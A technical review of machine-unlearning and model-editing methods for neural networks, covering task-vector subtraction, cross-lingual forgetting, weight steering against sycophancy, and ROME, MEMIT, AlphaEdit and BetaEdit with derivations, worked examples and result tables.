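Kim and colleagues also tried to make ordinary image classifiers forget a random tenth of their training images, and compared the results with classifiers retrained without those images. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the average gap from the retrained classifiers across four measures was 1.07 points for NegMerge and 1.62 for the best single vector. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, the gaps were 17.46 and 17.54, so neither method came close to retraining. Kim and colleagues expect NegMerge to carry over to language models because they use similar transformer designs, but all the experiments are on images.

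Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, tackle the same instability by averaging predictions. They found that unlearning worked less well when models built from different task vectors disagreed more in their predictions. Their method considers every mixture

τ = a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂ + … + a_Qτ_Q,

where the coefficients are zero or positive and add up to 1. With three vectors these mixtures fill a triangle, and with more they fill a higher-dimensional version of it called a simplex. Each mixture defines a slightly different model. Averaging the predictions of thousands of them would be slow, so Dong and colleagues derived a formula for the average over infinitely many mixtures drawn evenly from the simplex. This is not the same as averaging the vectors first, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. They developed the method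 for vision-language models, which connect images with text, so it too lacks a test on forgetting written facts.

### Weighting each parameter

Averaging makes a task vector more reliable, but an entry on which all the copies agree may still matter for the retain set. PerTA, the method of Cai and colleagues, addresses this by deciding separately for each weight how much of the vector to subtract:

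θ_new = θ_full − W ⊙ (θ_fgt − θ₀).

Each entry of W lies between 0 and 1. To calculate it, the developer measures the gradient of the loss for that weight once on the forget set (g_f) and once on the retain set (g_r). The simpler version uses absolute values:

w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|).

A second version squares the gradients, which approximates Fisher information, a standard measure of sensitivity. Squaring separates the two groups of weights more sharply. If g_f is 3 and g_r is 1, the first version subtracts 75% of the entry and the second subtracts 90%. If g_f is 1 and g_r is 3, the shares are 25% and 10%.

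These figures are averages for Llama-3.2 1B over the three forget-set sizes. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, where zero means the edited model matches one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. NPO+, the strongest training-based method in the comparison, is related to gradient ascent but gentler, and it also trains on the retain set.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Extraction strength, forgotten authors | Extraction strength, retained authors |
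|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.8 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
| Plain subtraction | −6.2 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| PerTA, absolute gradients | −0.7 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | −0.9 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |
| NPO+ | −3.5 | 0.493 | 0.122 | 0.316 |

PerTA repairs much of the damage, but extraction strength for the retained authors still falls by almost half. The loss was smaller in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, where extraction strength was 0.613 with squared gradients, 0.304 with plain subtraction, and 0.887 for the model that never saw the forgotten authors.

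Because every entry of W is below 1, some of the improvement could come from subtracting less. Cai and colleagues checked this by multiplying the whole vector by a single constant. A well-chosen constant gave reasonable results, but small changes to it made the results much worse. PerTA doesn't require searching for a constant. Gradients from a fifth of the data also worked about as well as gradients from all of it. One drawback is that the formula ignores the sign of the gradients, so it holds back a change equally whether it would help or harm the retain set.

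### Learning the vector from the forget inputs

In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) start from τ_m, the total change that training made to a layer, and look for the part that came from the forget set. This requires no fine-tuned copy of the model. Each training step changes a linear layer only along the directions of the inputs in that step, so the part due to the forget set should lie mostly in the directions of the forget-set inputs.

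The developer runs the forget and retain data through the model once and records each layer's inputs. From these come two projection matrices, P_F for the main directions of the forget inputs and P_R for those of the retain inputs. The forget vector τ_F is the one that makes the following sum small:

‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + λ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖².

The first term is large if some of the learned change still acts on forget inputs after the subtraction. The second is large if the subtraction disturbs retain inputs, and the third discourages large changes in general. Tang and colleagues restrict τ_F to a small number of forget directions, which gives the problem an exact solution. It keeps each direction in the proportion

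1 / (1 + γ + λσ²),

where σ measures the overlap with the retain directions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With γ = 0 and λ = 4, the method removes all of the learned change along a direction that only forget inputs use, half of it at σ = 0.5, and a fifth of it along a direction that both sets share fully. A very large λ would leave every shared direction alone, much like a null-space constraint.

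The main tests again used image classifiers. Tang and colleagues removed groups of five related classes, such as kinds of tree, from a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They scored each method by how closely the edited model's accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images matched that of a retrained model, with 1 for a perfect match. When the classifier started from a pre-trained network, the best version of Unmerge averaged 0.985. Plain subtraction averaged 0.858 and NegMerge 0.860, so the sign rule added almost nothing here. An earlier method that projects the weights away from the forget directions came much closer to Unmerge, at 0.962. Unmerge has three versions, and the best one changed with the dataset and the starting weights, so a developer who had to choose a version in advance might do somewhat worse.

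Tang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on TOFU with the 3-billion-weight Llama-3.2. Unmerge reached a forget quality of 0.13, reported as a plain p-value, and a utility of 0.630. The strongest competing method they ran, RMU, scored 0.09 and 0.633. RMU trains the model to scramble its hidden representations of the forget set. The differences in scores are small, and the language version of Unmerge used a different method to choose directions than the image versions did.

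The method can only remove what the forget samples have in common. When Tang and colleagues used it to forget half of the pictures of each kind of tree, accuracy fell equally on the other half. When they chose pictures at random from the training set, it changed almost nothing. This matters for privacy because the few records a person wants deleted may have little that distinguishes them from everyone else's. Tang and colleagues can measure this overlap before making an edit and warn that a request can't be met.

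### Removing the overlap with related tasks

Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, protect named skills instead of a general retain set. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find the task.** They replace the model's weights with random ones and train it on the task one layer at a time, with each trained matrix limited to rank 16. This gives a task matrix T for each layer they change.
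2. **Separate it from a related task.** They break T and the matrix of the related task into their main directions, called singular vectors, and remove from T whatever it shares with the other.
3. **Subtract.** They rebuild the matrix as T′ and subtract it from the original weights, so that W_new = W − T′.

The second step uses the Gram–Schmidt process. If v is a direction of the unwanted task and u a direction of the related one, it replaces v with

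v′ = v − ((v · u)/(u · u)) u.

For v = (2, 1) and u = (1, 1), the fraction is 3/2 and v′ is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to u. Subtracting v′ should therefore harm the related task less than subtracting v would, by the first-order argument for plain negation.

Lizzo and Heck tested the method on Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, far larger than most models in this literature. They used two pairs of related skills. The first pairs GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with plain arithmetic. The second pairs NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, with Natural Questions, which uses questions that people typed into Google. Each cell shows the original score, the score after subtracting T, and the score after subtracting T′.

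| Task removed | Score on that task | Related task | Score on the related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.483 → 0.017 → 0.087 | Arithmetic | 0.991 → 0.633 → 0.956 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.778 → 0.118 → 0.135 | Natural Questions | 0.680 → 0.263 → 0.628 |
| Natural Questions | 0.680 → 0.142 → 0.147 | NarrativeQA | 0.778 → 0.419 → 0.703 |
| Arithmetic | 0.991 → 0.028 → 0.825 | GSM8K | 0.483 → 0.087 → 0.461 |

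In the first three rows, the second step restored most of the related skill while barely reducing forgetting. It failed for arithmetic, where the model kept most of the skill that Lizzo and Heck wanted to remove. They suggest that the directions for arithmetic lie almost entirely inside those for word problems, so little remains to subtract once the shared part is protected. A model can hardly solve maths problems without arithmetic, so no choice of directions can remove arithmetic and leave the ability to solve those problems intact.

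The first step is harder to justify. T comes from a network that started with random weights, and there is no obvious reason its directions should line up with those of the pre-trained model. Task arithmetic failed when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried it on image models that also started from random weights. The scores show that the subtraction worked on these tasks, but Lizzo and Heck give no theory of why.

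### Forgetting in one language

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) later asked whether a model that passes a forgetting test in one language also passes it in others. They used TOFU translated into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with extra versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of a sample from each version. Lizzo and Heck edited the model by blending the two subtractions, W − αT′ − (1 − α)T, where α sets how strongly to protect related tasks.

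In English, with 10% of the authors to forget, the method reached a forget quality of 0.257 on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. This was above the pass mark of 0.1, and the model's utility fell only from 0.623 to 0.605. The six other methods tested all missed the mark, though FLAT came close at 0.084.

Forgetting in English carried over to Spanish (0.197), Italian (0.249) and Hindi in Latin letters (0.174), but not to Hindi in its own script (0.040). Unlearning in Hindi barely carried over to English. The model passed in Hindi (0.154) but failed in English (0.002). Testing only in the language used for the edit would have missed both failures.

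Lizzo and Heck trace this to how the model stores facts. The task matrices for different languages overlap considerably, but each also has a smaller part specific to its language. Subtracting the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while subtracting a language-specific part mainly affected that language.

They conclude that passing a fixed test is not evidence of privacy, because privacy requires that nobody can recover the information by any reasonable route, such as translation or rewording. Ren and colleagues describe a similar failure with gradient ascent on TOFU, where a model that no longer answered a full question could still answer when given only part of it.

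However, a model can also have low forget quality because it is badly damaged, since damage makes it fail the comparison used to compute the score. Gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's utility to zero and left its forget quality even lower than the unedited model's. Unlearning in English also lowered utility in Hindi from 0.410 to 0.284, and this damage may explain some of the low forget quality in Hindi. Trying to extract the facts in Hindi would test more directly whether the model still remembers them. The experiments also use invented facts that the models learned in fine-tuning, and Lizzo and Heck caution that models may store real personal information from pre-training differently.

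### Subtracting a trait

A trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has to be identified from examples of the behaviour, because there is no list of facts to forget. A model fine-tuned on sycophantic answers also learns their topic, length and style. The resulting task vector includes all of these, so subtracting it changes more than the trait.

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, deal with this by fine-tuning two copies of the model in opposite directions. One copy learns to show the trait and the other learns to show its opposite, and the difference between them is the direction of the trait:

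w = θ⁺ − θ⁻.

Both copies start from the same weights θ₀, so w is also the difference between their task vectors, τ⁺ − τ⁻. Suppose τ⁺ is (3, 2) and τ⁻ is (−1, 2). Both runs moved the second weight by the same amount, perhaps because both sets of answers had the same format. Subtracting gives w = (4, 0), which leaves out that shared change. The developer subtracts a multiple of w from the model's weights to weaken the trait, or adds one to strengthen it. Fierro and Roger call the method contrastive weight steering. If the two sets of examples differ in anything besides the trait, that difference also stays in w.

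Activation steering is an alternative to weight steering that leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden representations each time it runs. Both methods can reduce sycophancy, and both harm general abilities if pushed too far. In a comparison of the two, weight steering often had more effect on kinds of questions missing from the training examples before it caused this harm. Activation steering is easier to adjust or switch off, and it doesn't require two fine-tuning runs.

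Fierro and Roger also used the method to reduce side effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model more sycophantic or more willing to answer harmful requests. Subtracting the trait direction afterwards reduced both problems and kept the gains on the task, but Fierro and Roger describe the repair as partial.

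## How does a null-space constraint protect old knowledge during an edit?

A null-space constraint confines the weight change for a new fact to directions that a sample of existing knowledge hardly uses. The best-known example for language models is AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025. AlphaEdit adds the constraint to MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and grew out of ROME, a method for editing a single fact. All three methods change W, the second matrix of a feed-forward block, so that the key for a subject produces a new value. They differ in how they limit the effect on other keys.

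### ROME: one fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) comes from the same work by Meng and colleagues as causal tracing and CounterFact. To put the Space Needle in Paris, an editor goes through three steps:

1. Find the key. The editor runs the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. The average is the key k\*.
2. Find the value. With the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the building remains a building.
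3. Change the matrix so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step is a least-squares problem with a condition attached. If K holds the keys already in the layer and V their values, the new matrix Ŵ should minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. Assuming that pre-training left W as the best fit to the old pairs, the solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

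Λ is a column vector and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row vector, so their product is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. The numerator of Λ is the change in output that the edit requires, and the denominator scales it so that k\* produces exactly v\*.

The factor C⁻¹ protects other facts. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how heavily the stored keys use that direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides the part of k\* along each direction by its eigenvalue, so most of the change goes into directions that other keys seldom use. ROME therefore contains a mild form of the null-space idea.

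Nobody can list the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample. They ran random Wikipedia articles through the model and collected the key at every token until they had 100,000 keys.

ROME reached 100% efficacy and 96.4% generalisation on 7,500 CounterFact records, each applied to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. Specificity fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. On GPT-J, efficacy was 99.9% and generalisation was 99.1%, while specificity fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with a cautious form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it a little less fluent.

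In one odd error, GPT-2 XL described the video game *Sonic Drift 2* as a long-standing part of Microsoft Office after an edit that made Microsoft the game's developer. An edit also works in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location to Paris does not change what the model gives as Seattle's famous landmark.

ROME performs poorly after many edits to the same model. In later tests on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's performance began to fall at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were all about 50%, roughly chance level on CounterFact.

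### MEMIT: many facts and a penalty

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) replaces ROME's strict condition with a compromise. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and target values for all the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ those for the knowledge to preserve. MEMIT minimises the total error on both:

‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖².

The derivation takes three lines. If the original W is the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies

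WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ.

The edited matrix W + Δ has to satisfy the same kind of equation for old and new pairs together:

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing R = V₁ − WK₁ for the change in output that the new facts require, gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The formula needs only K₀K₀ᵀ, not the individual keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it by averaging kkᵀ over 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplying the average by a weight, which they set to 15,000 for GPT-J. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes this weight as setting how strongly the model retains old associations relative to new ones. In the original MEMIT tests, raising the weight improved specificity but reduced efficacy and generalisation. The overall score was highest at a weight of around 10,000.

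MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which keeps the change to each layer small. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the second supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest.

These changes let Meng and colleagues write 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in a single operation, with 98.9% efficacy and 88.6% generalisation. Specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Results were similar on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. The GPT-J edits took about seven and a half hours on one graphics card, and most of that time went on finding the target values one by one.

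A developer who maintains a model will usually need to edit it repeatedly, which is harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT on GPT-J with up to 2,000 CounterFact facts, edited one at a time. Specificity declined continuously as the edits accumulated, as it did with ROME, although ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits. Fang and colleagues blame the compromise in MEMIT's objective. They argue that it gives too much weight to the new facts, so each round of editing overfits to them slightly, and the model's hidden representations drift from their original distribution until its generated text breaks down.

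### The idea's origin in continual learning

A hard constraint is an alternative to a penalty. The idea came from research on continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks without access to all the earlier data. Ordinary training on a new task tends to overwrite what the network learned from the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed Adam-NSCL to prevent this. Fang and colleagues credit the method and follow its procedure for finding the null space.

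After each task, Adam-NSCL summarises each linear layer's inputs in a matrix like K₀K₀ᵀ. It takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U and forms the projection matrix P = UUᵀ. During training on the next task, the method multiplies every gradient by P before changing the weights, so the network can learn only in directions that the earlier tasks left nearly unused (*Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning*, 2021).

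*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) compares Adam-NSCL on image classifiers with EWC, an older method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Adam-NSCL finished with an average accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 70.8% for EWC, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 3 points with either method. On 25 tasks from Tiny ImageNet, Adam-NSCL was almost 7 points more accurate overall but lost slightly more accuracy on earlier tasks (7.2 points against 6.7). Its advantage over EWC therefore came from learning the new tasks better, and the null-space constraint still allowed some forgetting.

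Forgetting still occurs because the null space is only approximate. Its size is also a problem, because confining updates to it limits how much a network can still learn, as *LibContinual* (2025), a software library that collects many of these methods, notes. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) builds each weight update directly from the little-used directions, so no training step has to be projected afterwards.

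### AlphaEdit: the derivation

AlphaEdit applies the same projection to fact editing. The layer is linear, so the best edit within the free directions has an exact formula, and the weights need no gradient training.

The first step is to obtain K₀, which Fang and colleagues describe as 100,000 keys that encode subject–relation–object triples from Wikipedia. But the procedure they adopt from Meng and colleagues collects keys from running text, so K₀ is closer to a sample of ordinary prose than to a list of facts. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, each key has 14,336 entries, so K₀ would contain about 1.4 billion numbers. The square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ is about seven times smaller and has the same free directions. If xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0 for a direction x, multiplying on the right by x gives ‖xᵀK₀‖² = 0, so no key in K₀ has any component along x.

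Fang and colleagues then decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvalue for a direction is the sum of the squared components of all the preserved keys along it, so it is zero only if no preserved key has a component in that direction. Exact zeros are rare in practice because, with 100,000 varied keys and only 14,336 directions, almost every direction has at least a small component from some key. They therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue is no higher than 0.01. They put the eigenvectors for these directions into a matrix Û and form P = ÛÛᵀ.

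If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, any change of the form ΔP would leave the preserved outputs unchanged. This also holds for a series of edits, since ΔP₁K₀ and ΔP₂K₀ are both zero when each change has passed through the same projection. MEMIT doesn't guarantee this, and its small disturbances can add up. With a cutoff above zero, AlphaEdit's protection is also only approximate, and how much the preserved outputs change depends on the model and the keys.

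The projection makes MEMIT's penalty for disturbing K₀ unnecessary, so AlphaEdit drops it and minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

The first term asks the new keys to produce the new values. The second keeps the change small, and Fang and colleagues give it a weight of λ = 1. In the third, Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds, which the model should also keep. Setting the derivative to zero gives

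(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + λΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0,

and collecting the terms that contain ΔP gives the edit. Here it is beside the version of MEMIT for repeated editing:

| Method | Weight change |
|---|---|
| MEMIT | RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ |
| AlphaEdit | RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹ |

In the brackets, λI (a multiple of the identity matrix) replaces K₀K₀ᵀ, so the preserved keys now enter only through P. AlphaEdit computes P once for each layer and reuses it for every later edit, which adds almost no running time. On Llama 3, a batch of 100 edits took 223.2 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.5 with MEMIT.

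The projection protects the original sample K₀, but only the penalty on Kₚ protects earlier edits. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that earlier edits stay unaffected, although Fang and colleagues write that the solution affects neither kind of old knowledge.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three input dimensions, and the keys to preserve are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A new fact has the key (1, 0, 1), and its output has to change by R. The new key overlaps with the first preserved key, so an edit that ignores the overlap will change the outputs for both.

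Without protection for old keys, the smallest weight change that achieves the edit adds R/2 to both the first and third columns of W. The new key uses both columns, so its output changes by R/2 + R/2 = R, as required. But the preserved key (1, 0, 0) uses the first column, so its output shifts by R/2.

AlphaEdit may change only the third column of W, because the third direction is the only one these preserved keys leave free. If the edit adds d to that column, the objective is (d − R)² + λd², which is smallest at

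d = R/(1 + λ).

The output for (1, 0, 0) does not change. The output for the new key changes by R/(1 + λ), so it falls short of the target by Rλ/(1 + λ). This shortfall is about 1% of R when λ = 0.01 and half of R when λ = 1.

The edit falls short by Rλ/(s² + λ), where s is the length of the part of the new key that lies in the free directions, so the shortfall shrinks as s grows. In the example, s is 1. If the new key lies entirely within the directions used by the sample of preserved keys, s is zero and no projected edit, including AlphaEdit's, can change the layer's output for that key.

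MEMIT's formula, applied to these keys, also avoids the careless edit. It changes only the third column, by exactly R, so it reaches the target without disturbing either preserved key. A penalty on disturbing preserved keys is enough to find a direction when those keys leave it completely free.

The methods give different results when the preserved keys have a small component in the free direction. Suppose we add a third preserved key, (0, 0, 0.05). The third eigenvalue is then 0.0025, which is below AlphaEdit's cutoff, so P stays the same. The following table gives each change as a share of R.

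| Edit | Change for the new key (target 100%) | Shift for (1, 0, 0) | Shift for (0, 0, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 100% | 50% | 2.5% |
| ROME | 100% | 0.25% | 5.0% |
| MEMIT, K₀K₀ᵀ weighted by 1 | 99.8% | 0.25% | 5.0% |
| MEMIT, K₀K₀ᵀ weighted by 400 | 50.1% | 0.12% | 2.5% |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 0.01 | 99.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

With MEMIT, extra protection weakens the edit, because the heavier weight halves both the disturbance and the edit. AlphaEdit avoids this trade-off for heavily used directions, where it allows no change. It gives no special protection to directions below the cutoff, so it disturbs the little-used key as much as ROME does.

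Edits can interfere with each other when free directions run short. If the preserved keys are again the original two, and a second edit has the key (0, 1, 1) and needs a change of R₂, the only available column is the third, which the first edit already uses. AlphaEdit now minimises (d − R₂)² + λd² + d², where the last term protects the first edit, which gives d = R₂/(2 + λ). With a small λ, the second edit achieves only about half of its target and shifts the output for the first edited fact by the same amount. Real layers have far more free directions, but still a finite number, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* found that performance degraded after around 5,000 edits.

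### The original results

Fang and colleagues tested repeated editing by applying 2,000 CounterFact facts to a model in 20 batches of 100, then measuring all of them at the end. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. RECT is a variant that limits the size of each weight change. Fluency measures how varied the model's word sequences are, so repetitive text scores lower.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
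|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 | 234 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 449 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 527 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 |

AlphaEdit is far ahead on every measure. MEMIT's low fluency and its scores on a two-option test, which are not much better than chance, suggest that the model had largely broken down by the end. On zsRE, Llama 3 answered 94.5% of the edited questions correctly after AlphaEdit but only 34.6% after MEMIT, slightly fewer than the 37.0% it answered correctly before any edit.

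The gap is much smaller on the older models. On GPT-J, efficacy was 98.6% for MEMIT and 99.8% for AlphaEdit, and the main difference was in specificity, which was 63.6% for MEMIT and 75.5% for AlphaEdit. On GPT-2 XL, specificity was 60.5% for MEMIT and 66.4% for AlphaEdit. Part of MEMIT's collapse on Llama 3 may come from the settings, because Fang and colleagues used the same weight of 15,000 that Meng and colleagues had chosen for GPT-J. A different value might have worked better.

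Fang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania, then asked how to get there. The model edited with MEMIT produced incoherent phrases about seas and islands, while the one edited with AlphaEdit wrote fluent directions set in Romania, although it named Bari, an Italian city, as the capital.

AlphaEdit still did considerable damage to neighbouring facts. Specificity on Llama 3 fell by more than 21 points, from 89.5% to 67.9%. In one CounterFact record, the edit moves the Mexican municipality of Acolman to Poland, and the specificity prompts ask about places such as Guadalajara and Cancún. The projection protects such a place only if its key lies within the directions that K₀ covers. For a single edit, the output for a neighbour with the key n shifts by

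R(Pk · Pn)/(s² + λ),

where k is the key of the edited subject. If the two subjects have similar components in the free directions, the neighbour moves almost as far as the subject itself. Related places probably do share such components, since their keys come from the same layer and encode similar things.

A larger sample of preserved keys should reduce this spillover, and another experiment supports that. When Fang and colleagues computed K₀ from a tenth of the usual data, specificity on Llama 3 fell further, from 67.9% to 56.1%, while efficacy fell only from 98.9% to 95.2%. With fewer keys, more directions wrongly appear safe to edit. The result is good evidence that the projection protects neighbouring facts, and that this protection is only as broad as the sample.

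Fang and colleagues also added the projection to three existing methods, MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE. They changed nothing else, so this test isolates the effect of the projection better than the main comparison does. Editing scores rose by 28% on average and scores for general abilities by 43%. Llama 3 kept its original performance on six general language tasks, including judging grammar and classifying film reviews, after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Scores with the other methods had fallen close to zero by 2,000 edits.

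AlphaEdit worked less well on some other models. On Phi-1.5, its efficacy was only 70.8%, though RECT's was lower still at 58.2%. Keeping an edit away from old knowledge also does not connect the new fact to the rest of what the model knows. MQuAKE tests whether a model can work out the consequences of an edit, using questions that combine the edited fact with others. GPT-J scored 5.0 on it after AlphaEdit and 3.4 after MEMIT, and prompting the model to reason step by step raised these scores only to 9.1 and 6.1.

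## Does the null-space guarantee hold in practice?

The guarantee holds only approximately, because the keys that AlphaEdit protects usually leave no direction completely free. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) notes that K₀K₀ᵀ, the matrix computed from these keys, may have full rank, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) describes this as the typical case. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, so projecting an edit onto it would reduce the edit to zero. AlphaEdit avoids this by treating directions with eigenvalues below a cutoff as free, even if some protected keys use them slightly.

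### Knowledge leakage

In the three-dimensional worked example, AlphaEdit could change only the third column of W. Suppose the preserved keys now include (0, 0, 0.1). The eigenvalue for the third direction is 0.1² = 0.01, which is at the cutoff, so AlphaEdit still treats the direction as free. An edit that adds a vector d to the third column shifts the output for this key by 0.1d.

The shifts can add up over several edits. If ten edits each add a vector of length 1, and each shifts the preserved output by a tenth of its vector, the total shift depends on the vectors' directions. If they all point the same way, the output moves by 1, the full length of one edit. If they are perpendicular to one another, it moves by 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

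Liu, Liu and Li call this effect knowledge leakage and measure it as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖,

where Δ is the sum of all the edits so far. With an exact null space it would stay at zero. When they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, leakage under AlphaEdit grew steadily and was often larger than under MEMIT. This is possible because MEMIT penalises disturbance to preserved keys in every direction, while AlphaEdit has no such penalty below its cutoff. The measure also depends on the size of the edits, so a method that writes facts more strongly can leak more even if it chooses its directions equally well.

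### Why neighbouring facts still change

Leakage only partly explains why specificity on Llama 3 fell from 89.5% to 67.9% in the original AlphaEdit test. The keys of related subjects can also lie partly outside the directions that K₀ covers, so specificity could fall even with an exact null space.

Editing several layers may also break the guarantee. AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, and any change to a neighbour's output in layer 4 also alters its key in layer 5. The projection matrix P comes from the unedited model's keys, so it may not protect the altered ones. But the damage varies between models. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, specificity on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell only from 84.0% to 80.0% after the same number of edits.

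### Remembering earlier edits

AlphaEdit's penalty for disturbing the keys of earlier edits (Kₚ) also helps preserve general abilities. In one test, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with and without the penalty. Removing it lowered efficacy from 95.6% to zero and the model's score on MMLU, a general exam, from 59.8 to 10.0.

They explain this with a theorem that accounting for earlier keys makes the total weight change smaller, provided that the edits do not conflict. Two edits conflict if the products of the matching entries in their weight changes add up to a negative number. In the worked example, suppose the two edits that compete for the third column each need the same change R. With a very small λ, an editor that ignores the first edit's key changes the column by 2R in total, while one that accounts for it changes the column by 1.5R. Accounting for the key therefore reduces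 the shift for the preserved key (0, 0, 0.1) from 0.2R to 0.15R.

The theorem limits the size of the total weight change but not the leakage, which also depends on the direction of the change. Its assumption can fail when several edits concern the same subject, such as updates to a politician's job, party and home town. It can also fail if the editor takes the key from the last token of the prompt instead of from the subject's name, because many prompts end in the same word, such as "is". With last-token keys, efficacy on Llama 3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000.

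BetaEdit, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, restores the penalty on K₀ that AlphaEdit had dropped:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + C)P)⁻¹, with C = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ.

It also recomputes P from C every 1,000 edits, so that directions used by earlier edits no longer count as free. In the worked example, a single edit then has the size

d = R/(1 + λ₂ + 0.01λ₁).

With λ₁ = 100 and a very small λ₂, both the edit and its leakage are about half as large. Editing therefore trades off against preservation again, but only within the nearly free directions.

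Liu and colleagues tested the methods by making CounterFact edits one at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction, which is stricter than the usual comparison of two answers. The table shows efficacy for three methods, all of which keep a record of earlier edits.

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
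| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

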